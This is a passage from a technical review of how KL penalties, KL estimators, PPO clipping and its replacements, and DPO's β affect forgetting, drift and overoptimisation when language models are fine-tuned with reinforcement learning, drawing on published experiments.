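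In a more direct causal test on the toy task, forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so many different sets of labels were fully accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set was closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on that set caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

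Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the reference model because it reweights responses that the model already writes. For rewards of 0 and 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct policy with the least drift. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer a probability of 0.20, another correct answer 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.75. The closest fully correct policy gives the two correct answers 0.80 and 0.20, which is a drift of 1.39 nats. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use the rarer answer leads to a drift of 3.00 nats with the same accuracy. Real reinforcement learning runs may not reach the closest policy. Nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs on the 1-or-2 task settled on a single answer.

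Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also trains on wrong answers. A version trained only on the model's own correct answers drifted about as little as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that DPO may also cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does, but unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, and its wrong answers came from a different model.

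Training without a KL penalty did little harm in these runs, while Gao and colleagues saw drift grow until quality fell. The reward probably explains much of the difference, because once every answer is correct, further changes to the policy can't increase a success-or-failure reward.

### Is KL a good measure of harmful drift?

KL is a useful gauge of drift within one method and set-up. The gold score peaked at a similar KL across policy sizes, and KL predicted forgetting better than changes in weights did. KL is much less reliable for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to overoptimise. The two methods' results looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. A KL that is safe for PPO may therefore be too high or too low for DPO.

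KL also counts every change in probability, whether or not it matters to a reader. If a policy starts every answer with a polite phrase that the reference used 1% of the time, this adds 4.6 nats to the KL and may do no harm. Giving dangerous advice in 1% of answers, when the reference gave it once in a million, adds only 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues make the general point that some changes increase KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-targeted ones can alter behaviour substantially.

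The quality measurements can also be wrong. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold and proxy reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture. If they also shared errors, those errors would inflate the gold score, and the measured peak would be at too large a drift. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their gold model from the Llama family and their proxies from the Qwen family. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with human labellers, so the evidence for the general shape doesn't come only from synthetic labels. The evidence for the exact drift at which quality peaks is much weaker.

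Human judgements can go wrong in the same way. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers had wanted broader quality. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copied text because it was quick, and admitted that they hadn't caught this during data collection.

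## Experiments on how the KL term is estimated and where it is added

The drift figures in these experiments and the penalty applied in training are both estimates, because an exact KL divergence needs a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up. Training code instead estimates the divergence from the few responses the policy has just generated. Developers can use several formulas for this, and can put the result in the reward or in the loss. Some combinations of formula and placement penalise the divergence that β should control, some penalise a different one, and one has no penalising effect.

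### Three estimators

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a blog post, now known as k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled token, let u be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the ordinary log-ratio. In the earlier yes/no example, where training raised "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, the true divergence is 0.368 nats.

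| Sampled token | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (90% of samples) | 0.56 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| "no" (10% of samples) | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that they average to the true divergence, while k2 comes out too low here. k3 is popular because it is never negative and varies little when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy gave "yes" 0.6, the standard deviation of k1 would be 36 times that of k3. At 0.9 the advantage has gone, and k3 varies slightly more than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that k3's variance can even be infinite when the two distributions differ enough in their tails.

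According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the AlpacaFarm code replaces negative values of k1 with zero, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate. In the example, this raises the average from 0.368 to 0.529. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) instead uses the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each sampled position. This estimate is less noisy and stays unbiased, but it takes more memory.

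### Reward or loss

PPO pipelines usually subtract β × k1 from the reward. The update treats this estimate as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, as it does with the reward model's score. GRPO instead adds β × k3 to the loss and differentiates k3 directly.

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient. Changing the policy changes the estimate for each response, and it also changes how often the policy writes that response. For an unbiased estimate k, the product rule gives

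∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k × ∇log π

Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, and adding it to the reward gives only the second. With k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The gradient from k1 in the loss is therefore zero on average, while k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient.

The table shows the average gradient in the yes/no example with respect to the log-odds of "yes". The correct value is 0.198. A positive number means the penalty pushes the probability of "yes" back down towards 0.5.

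| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

With k1 in the loss, each sampled "yes" contributes 0.1 to the gradient and each "no" contributes −0.9, so nine "yes" samples cancel one "no". Raising β makes the individual contributions larger but leaves their average at zero, so it only adds noise.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradients that k2 and k3 give when used in the loss. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient is correct because differentiating it produces the log-ratio times ∇log π. k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

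k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference in this example. The rare token "no" gets a larger penalty than "yes", so the policy learns to write it even less often. For a single token, this set-up amounts to maximising

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The last term grows without limit as the policy's probability of any token that the reference model could generate approaches zero, so no optimal policy exists for any value of β.

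### Four configurations compared

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with the starting model as the reference. The reward came from checking the final answer. They sampled each batch from the current policy, with five responses per prompt, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The final evaluations used three seeds and covered two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of college science questions.

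| Configuration | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased towards the forward KL | Stable, with lower final scores than k1 in the reward |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the values in between. The stable runs looked like training without a penalty, as expected mathematically. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.5 and found that its progress with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from that of a run with no KL term. The added noise apparently harms training in some set-ups but not in others.

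At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on science with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 47.6% accuracy would count as 19%. Llama's gains were larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%), so the results don't show that either subject generally benefits more.

A further test suggests that the cause is the biased gradient rather than k3 itself. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. Using k3 in both places beat using it in the loss alone and gave the best science scores of all the configurations, though k1 in the reward remained best on mathematics.

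### Equal β and equal drift

The main comparison uses the same β for every configuration, but the policy may still drift further from the reference model in some configurations than in others. Larger values of β lowered scores throughout, and in a separate task on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a run with no penalty did best. A configuration could therefore score higher simply because it restrained the policy less at the same β. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, but that is the divergence this configuration penalises, and they say the measurement doesn't explain the difference in scores.

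Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH at β = 0.001 and plotted training reward against drift, which is a fairer comparison. k3 in the loss and a correct gradient followed similar curves, while k1 in the loss gained the least reward for its drift. They attribute the similarity to the two directions of KL being nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference. In that range, choosing between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient may mostly change how far a run drifts, much as changing the KL coefficient did for Gao and colleagues.

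The forms separate at larger drifts. With k1 in the reward, the KL term multiplies ∇log π by −log u. With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − u:

| Response's probability under the policy, relative to the reference | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as high | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.1 times as high | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| One twentieth as high | −3.0 | −19 |

With k3 in the loss, the gradient of a response's log-probability is multiplied by at most 1, however much more likely the response becomes than it was under the reference policy. If a response becomes much less likely, k3 can produce a very large update on the rare occasions when the policy samples it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment at β = 0.5, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and the rewards varied less.

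Tang and Munos tested a much larger gap between the trained model and its reference by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the whole objective. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. This shows that the bias in k3's gradient can be serious, though few preference-training runs start so far from their reference.

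### Whole responses and single tokens

Code commonly computes the KL loss token by token. This omits the effect of a token on what comes after it. In the earlier four-token response, a gradient for the whole response multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards:

| Token | Its own log-ratio (token-level loss) | Sum from this token on (whole response) |
|---|---|---|
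| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The token-level loss raises the probability of the second token, which is less likely under the policy than under the reference. The whole-response gradient lowers that probability because a later token has a log-ratio of 1.0. In the distillation test, whole-response gradients reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss.

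This limits the case for k2. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, and recommend both. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) also says k2 gives the right gradient. But the proof treats a response as a single action, so k2 is half the square of the response's total log-ratio. Summing k2 over separate tokens instead gives the gradient in the middle column of the table, which Tang and Munos call a partial gradient. Shah and colleagues left k2 out because it is a biased estimate of the divergence, so their experiments don't show how it compares with k1 in the reward.

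All these analyses find that k1 in the loss doesn't restrain the policy when the samples are fresh, but they differ on k3. Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug, because its restraining effect comes from a term that was only there to reduce variance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat both directions of KL as legitimate designs and derive a loss for each. Neither direction was clearly better in their results. In one pair of runs with Qwen3-4B, the forward KL finished with the higher score on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition (59.1% to 57.1%), and the reverse KL did so on the 2025 problems (50.7% to 48.3%). Calling k3 a bug is fair when the stated aim is to penalise the reverse KL, but a developer who wants the forward KL could choose it deliberately.

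### Stale samples

When the responses come from an older policy, the KL term needs a correction too. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio, but not the KL term. Differentiating the product of k3 and the ratio gives two terms, by the product rule. In the yes/no example they add up to 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, which is the correct value even on the first update, when the ratio is exactly 1. The correction applies to the token-level divergence. With k1 in the reward, PPO already applies its ratio and clip to the KL term, because the term is part of the advantage.

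Shah and colleagues also studied asynchronous training, where generation continues while the policy updates, so responses are always somewhat out of date. None of their four configurations has an unbiased gradient for the whole-response divergence in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at β = 0.005 with three degrees of staleness. Training was unstable with no KL term, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation. A KL penalty can therefore be useful even with a reliable reward, because it can keep training stable when the data is stale.

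### Why β isn't portable between libraries

Two code libraries can accept the same β and optimise different objectives. Take the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let each response be a single token. At β = 1, the optimum depends on the configuration:

| Configuration at β = 1 | First response | Second response | Third response | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 nats |
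| k3 in the loss | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.49 nats |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 nats |

Normalisation also affects the balance between the reward and the KL term. Liu and colleagues describe PPO-style code that preserves this balance by subtracting the KL term from the reward and then normalising the result. GRPO divides only the reward by its standard deviation within the group of responses to a prompt, so the relative strength of the penalty varies between prompts even though β is fixed. If four of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the rewards, which is equivalent to halving β. If one of eight is correct, the effect is close to dividing β by three.

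The reference policy can also differ. Zhang and colleagues periodically replace theirs with the current policy, so β limits how far the policy drifts after the last replacement, not from the start of training.

Shah and colleagues list the settings for using k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, which each use different option names. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that the gradient errors might affect. Because library code changes, repeating a run requires the library's version and KL settings as well as β. DPO avoids this problem because its loss doesn't estimate a KL divergence.

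### What carries over to learned reward models

The experiments on language models here used verifiable rewards or, in the distillation test, no reward. The gradient results don't depend on the source of the reward, so k1 in the loss also fails to restrain the policy with a learned reward model. The consequences could be worse there than on MATH, where a missing penalty often did no harm, because Gao and colleagues found that long optimisation against a learned reward model eventually reduces quality.

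The benefit of putting k1 in the reward may not be the same size when the reward is learned. Policies trained on learned rewards can reach a KL of tens of nats from the reference policy, where the estimators differ most, so the choice could matter more than it did on MATH. It could also matter less if developers tune β separately for each form of the penalty and stop training at a similar KL. A direct test would train policies with each form against a learned reward model, compare them at equal KL, and measure quality with a separate judge.

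The older preference-training results are less likely to have this problem. Shah and colleagues report that the early work on summarisation and InstructGPT used k1, and InstructGPT put it in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. This form can still go wrong, as in the AlpacaFarm variant, which replaces negative values of k1 with zero. In the yes/no example, that change cuts the penalty's gradient from 0.198 to 0.053, so the same β has about a quarter of its intended effect.

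## Experiments that change or remove the PPO clip

The clip limits how much one batch can change the policy, separately from any form of KL penalty. The most direct way to measure its effect is to remove or replace it and keep the rest of the training the same. Researchers first did this with simulated robots, where minor details of the code mattered at least as much as the clip. In language models, the effect of changing or removing the clip depends largely on how many updates each batch gets and how old its responses are.

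### What the clip contributed in robotics

PPO's standard code included small additions that TRPO's code lacked, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, trained simulated robots to walk and hop with different combinations of these additions and the algorithms' own limits:

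| Version | Limit on each batch | Additions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Clip | Yes | Baseline |
| Bare PPO | Clip | No | Worse than standard PPO |
| PPO without the clip | None | Yes | Close to standard PPO |
| Standard TRPO | KL constraint | No | Worse than standard PPO |
| TRPO with PPO's additions | KL constraint | Yes | Close to standard PPO or better |

Most of PPO's lead over TRPO therefore came from the additions. Probability ratios also regularly went beyond the clip range during training, as Wang and colleagues had found.

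Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) came to a more favourable conclusion about the clip in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They varied more than 50 design choices and trained about 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. PPO's clipped loss beat the alternatives, including a plain policy gradient, on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. They advise starting with ε = 0.25 and trying both lower and higher values.

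The two studies tested the clip differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew many of the other settings at random, which favours a loss that still works when those settings are imperfect. The clip may make PPO easier to tune without being essential to a well-tuned run.

### A clip that is seldom active

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference training needs less protection against destructive updates than training a robot controller does, because it starts from a capable language model rather than random weights. In the paper's PPO runs, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and training without it did no harm.

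The same paper also compared PPO with simpler policy gradient methods that have no clip. The simplest raises or lowers the log-probability of a whole response in proportion to its reward. Its win rate was about 3 percentage points higher than PPO's on Reddit summaries and about 20 points higher on assistant dialogues with a Llama model. RLOO, which first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, did even better.

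These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the clip. The simpler methods also drop the value function and treat a response as a single action, so PPO may have done worse because its value function predicted rewards badly.

### Two KL penalties in place of a penalty and a clip

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO's two limits come into conflict as training proceeds. In their account, PPO can search only where the region near the reference overlaps the region near the sampling policy. As the sampling policy moves away from the reference, the overlap shrinks and excludes policies with high rewards. Their alternative puts both ties into the reward:

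r − β × [α × log(π/π_ref) + (1 − α) × log(π/π_old)]

Here α is the reference model's share of the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was trained on prompts that ask for help, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored the responses. The last two columns give win rates on 1,000 test prompts.

| Version | Weight on the reference KL | Passes over each batch | Learning rate | Against the starting model | Against standard PPO |
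|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.03 | 4 | 0.000001 | 80.87% | |
| Two KL terms, no clip | 0.006 | 1 | 0.000003 | 88.40% | 58.52% |
| Two KL terms and a clip | 0.009 | 1 | 0.000003 | 90.37% | 60.39% |

The table shows why the gain is hard to attribute. The two-KL versions used a higher learning rate, fewer passes and a much weaker KL penalty towards the reference. He and colleagues searched KL coefficients for PPO only down to 0.01, so they never tried PPO with a penalty as weak as in either alternative. The model that supplied the training rewards was also the judge, so some of the improvement could be overoptimisation.

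The version that kept the clip scored highest, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping hurt performance either. However, the two-point gap on 1,000 prompts could be chance, and the two versions also differed in α and β.

The overlap argument itself treats both limits as fences. But a policy can always pay for more drift if the reward is high enough, and the clip's region moves with every batch. If each batch trained the two-KL policy all the way to its optimum, and the rewards stayed fixed, repeated batches would lead to

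π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/(αβ))

This is the same optimum that a standard KL penalty with the small coefficient αβ would give. The second KL term changes how quickly the policy reaches it.

He et al. built their final method, DAR, on the same objective. DAR fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to those with high advantages. Averaged over three tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge, DAR beat the starting model 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Keeping the policy close to the sampling policy, which limits the change in each batch, did not replace keeping it close to the reference. When they removed the reference term by setting α to 0, responses became needlessly long and 8% lacked an end marker.

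### The limit on rare tokens

Because the clip limits relative change, a rare token can gain far less probability in a batch than a common one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this limits exploration by making the policy's choices less random and its responses to a prompt more alike.

Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows at the maximum rate then passes 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it could let training push the probabilities of rare tokens almost to zero.

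DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and testing it on the 2024 AIME problems. Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit, increased the score from 36% to 38%, while all the changes together increased it from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher therefore accounted for 2 of the 20 percentage points gained, though its effect might have differed if the changes had been added in another order.

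Qi and colleagues tested the limit on rare tokens more directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with limits of 0.2 and 0.28, then removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1:

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect |
|---|---|
| Upper only | Choices stayed varied, but learning was little faster |
| Lower only | Learning was much faster at first, then rewards fell as variety collapsed |
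| Both | Fast and stable learning |

These results partly support DAPO. Loosening only the lower limit did lead to collapse, but raising only the upper limit didn't speed up training much. Faster training apparently required lowering the probability of rare tokens in bad answers as well as raising the probability of those in good ones.

The clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which Qi and colleagues take as evidence that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists are based on how often the clip blocked each token, so common tokens would appear on them even if the clip affected all words equally. The lists also include "the" and commas.

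Their replacement for the clip, DPPO, blocks an update when two conditions hold: the token's ratio is moving away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, and the policy's distribution at that position has changed by more than a threshold δ. The exact change requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The simplest version of DPPO therefore measures only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is a lower bound on the total variation distance. The upward limits compare as follows:

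| Probability under the sampling policy | Clip at 0.2 | Clip-Higher at 0.28 | DPPO at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.000128 | 0.2001 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.7 |

Qi and colleagues present DPPO as looser than PPO's clip for rare tokens and stricter for common ones. One version limits the absolute change in a token's probability to δ, which they set to 0.2 in most of their large runs with this version. This limit is looser than a clip at 0.2 for rare tokens, but it isn't stricter for common ones, because 20% of a probability is never more than 0.2. It would even allow their example of a dangerous change, from 0.99 to 0.80, which is a change of only 0.19. Another version limits the KL divergence to 0.05 nats and would block that change.

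Both versions learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher in all five large mathematics experiments, which used Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The success of the looser version suggests that most of the benefit came from freeing rare tokens from the clip. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well as the sampled one made little difference. DPPO worked about equally well with δ from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas results with the clip varied more with its upper limit.

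### Keeping a gradient beyond the limit

Because the clip doesn't pull back a ratio that has passed its limit, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clip with a quadratic penalty that an earlier method had used in simulated control tasks:

objective for one token = ρ × A − |A| × (ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

The objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative. A positive slope pushes the ratio up, and a negative slope pushes it down. For an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slopes of this objective and the clipped one compare as follows:

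| Probability ratio | Slope with the clip | Slope with the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The penalty slows the change in a token's probability before the ratio reaches the limit and pulls the probability back afterwards. It still depends on the ratio, so it doesn't solve the problem with rare tokens. If updates to other tokens raised a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the slope would be −494.

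Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Rewards rose more slowly at first with the quadratic penalty than with GRPO's clip, and final accuracy was about the same. The penalty had an advantage only when they reused each batch many times.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, restrain the whole distribution at each token position. If its KL divergence from the sampling policy exceeds a bound, their method replaces it with the closest distribution that meets the bound:

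projected probability is proportional to π_old^(η/(η+1)) × π^(1/(η+1))

A numerical search finds the η that just satisfies the bound. Suppose the sampling policy gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each, the updated policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the bound is 0.05 nats. The projection then gives "yes" a probability of about 0.66. With only two tokens, the projected distribution stays fixed at that point, but with more tokens it can still move along the edge of the allowed region, so some gradient remains. An extra loss term pulls the network's actual output towards the projection.

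Storing full distributions over more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory. TROLL keeps at most 64 tokens per position, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability. Becker and colleagues compared it with the clip on mathematics problems held out from training:

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy with the clip | Accuracy with TROLL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
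| Qwen3-8B, PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 32.4% | 35.3% |

Across two models, five ways of estimating advantages and three sets of problems, the clip did better than TROLL in only 2 of 30 comparisons. On code, TROLL improved success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points. The two methods restrained about the same share of tokens, so TROLL's advantage didn't come simply from restraining more tokens.

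One of the five algorithms, GSPO, scored zero on Qwen3-8B with the clip and 70.6% with TROLL. GSPO clips the ratio of a whole response, so the zero may reflect an unsuitable clip range rather than a weakness of clipping in general. There is a milder concern that the clip was poorly tuned in the tests of all three replacements, because their developers ran those tests and had more reason to tune the new method than the old one. They also mainly compared their methods with the clip, so the results don't rank TROLL, DPPO and the quadratic penalty.

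### Why stale batches need a limit

The clip and its replacements have almost no effect when each fresh batch is used for only one update. When Çağatan and colleagues increased the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16, GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the quadratic penalty kept training stable. Becker and colleagues also found that the clip performed worse with larger batches, where later updates use older data, while TROLL still performed well.

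Removing the limit altogether can make training collapse much sooner. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. They updated the model four times on each batch and used a low-precision number format, which makes the programs that generate text and compute gradients give more different results. Two methods with no limit collapsed despite a small learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100% accuracy.

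They then looked for the weakest limit that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates on a token from a bad answer once the token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5. This blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that the clip was active less than 5% of the time therefore doesn't show that the clip was unnecessary. Their runs without it are better evidence of that.

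The choice of probabilities from which the limit is measured also matters. Some training code recomputes the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training program and clips against those, instead of using the probabilities recorded during generation. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to a stable DPPO run, the run collapsed.

Asynchronous training adds to the problem because its batches are always somewhat stale. A limit on each batch matters more there than in the preference-training runs of 2024, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other. More reuse and older data also reduce the compute or time needed for training, so a better limit could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the best possible score.

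### Tests with learned reward models

Most of the evidence for the replacements comes from mathematics and code tasks with verifiable rewards. Çağatan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model, using RLOO's advantages with either the clip or the quadratic penalty. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, and IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions.

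| Version | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 59.6 |
| Clip, with KL penalty | 18.2 | 7.3 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| Clip, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| Quadratic, with KL penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 55.6 |
| Quadratic, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 22.5 | 54.2 |

The judges' uncorrected preferences were similar across versions, but the quadratic versions gained less from long answers and lost less of the SFT model's ability to follow instructions. Replacing the clip made more difference on IFEval than removing the KL penalty did. This is similar to Gao and colleagues' unexplained observation that PPO's own limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit KL penalty. The quadratic penalty also slows training, so the differences may only reflect less drift from the SFT model. Comparing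 the models at equal drift would show whether the penalty has any other effect.

By contrast, DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO. After 150 steps with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reward was 51.3 for DPPO and 36.7 for GRPO. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 59.4 before training to 80.9 with DPPO and 77.1 with GRPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.3, but Qi and colleagues report that later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which they attribute to overoptimisation. A limit that lets the policy learn faster can also lead to overoptimisation sooner, so switching to one may require stopping earlier or strengthening the KL penalty.

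## Experiments that vary β in DPO

DPO has no clip, and its standard loss doesn't adjust β during a run, so developers usually choose one value before training. The developers of two well-known open models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, used Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1. In later experiments, the best value has ranged from 0.01 to 5.

### What the sweeps found

In a 2024 study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues trained three chat models on UltraFeedback. This dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models and a GPT-4 score for each answer. Each training pair contains the highest-scoring answer to a prompt and one of the other three, picked at random. The runs lasted three epochs, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

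Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, varied β while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on long sums that it had already solved in eight out of eight attempts. Both answers in a pair were therefore correct, and the model itself judged which was better. They tested the model on 200 harder sums and measured pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed.

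| Sweep | Model | Values of β | Measure | Best β | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral 7B | 0.005 to 0.1 | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.01 | 12.4% and 16.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Tulu 2 7B | 0.005 to 0.1 | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.02 | 7.9% and 10.5%; degenerate text at 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen2 1.5B | 0.001 to 0.1 | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.02 | 4.8% and 5.9%; degenerate text at 0.001 |
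| Hiss and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B base | 0.1 to 5 | Pass@1 on sums | 5 | 5.1% and 13.6% |

The 2024 scores are low by current standards. In He and colleagues' SP²DPO experiments, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 39% on AlpacaEval before any DPO. The older curves still show how scores vary with β, but they don't establish the exact optimum. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so a score of 16% has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, and Liu and colleagues give one score per setting. Mistral's scores of 16.25% at β = 0.01 and 16.06% at β = 0.02 are therefore indistinguishable, and the Qwen2 results don't identify a best value.

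The clearer pattern is a cliff on the low side. Tulu 2 scored 10.46% at β = 0.02 but 7.86% at 0.01, which is below the 8.50% it scored before DPO, and at 0.005 its text fell apart. Setting β too high cost less. At 0.1, ten times its best value, Mistral lost about 2 points and still scored nearly twice as much as the SFT model. Hiss and colleagues also found that values at the low end of their grid did the damage:

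| Training | Pass@1 | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.0% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 14.62% | 51.0% |

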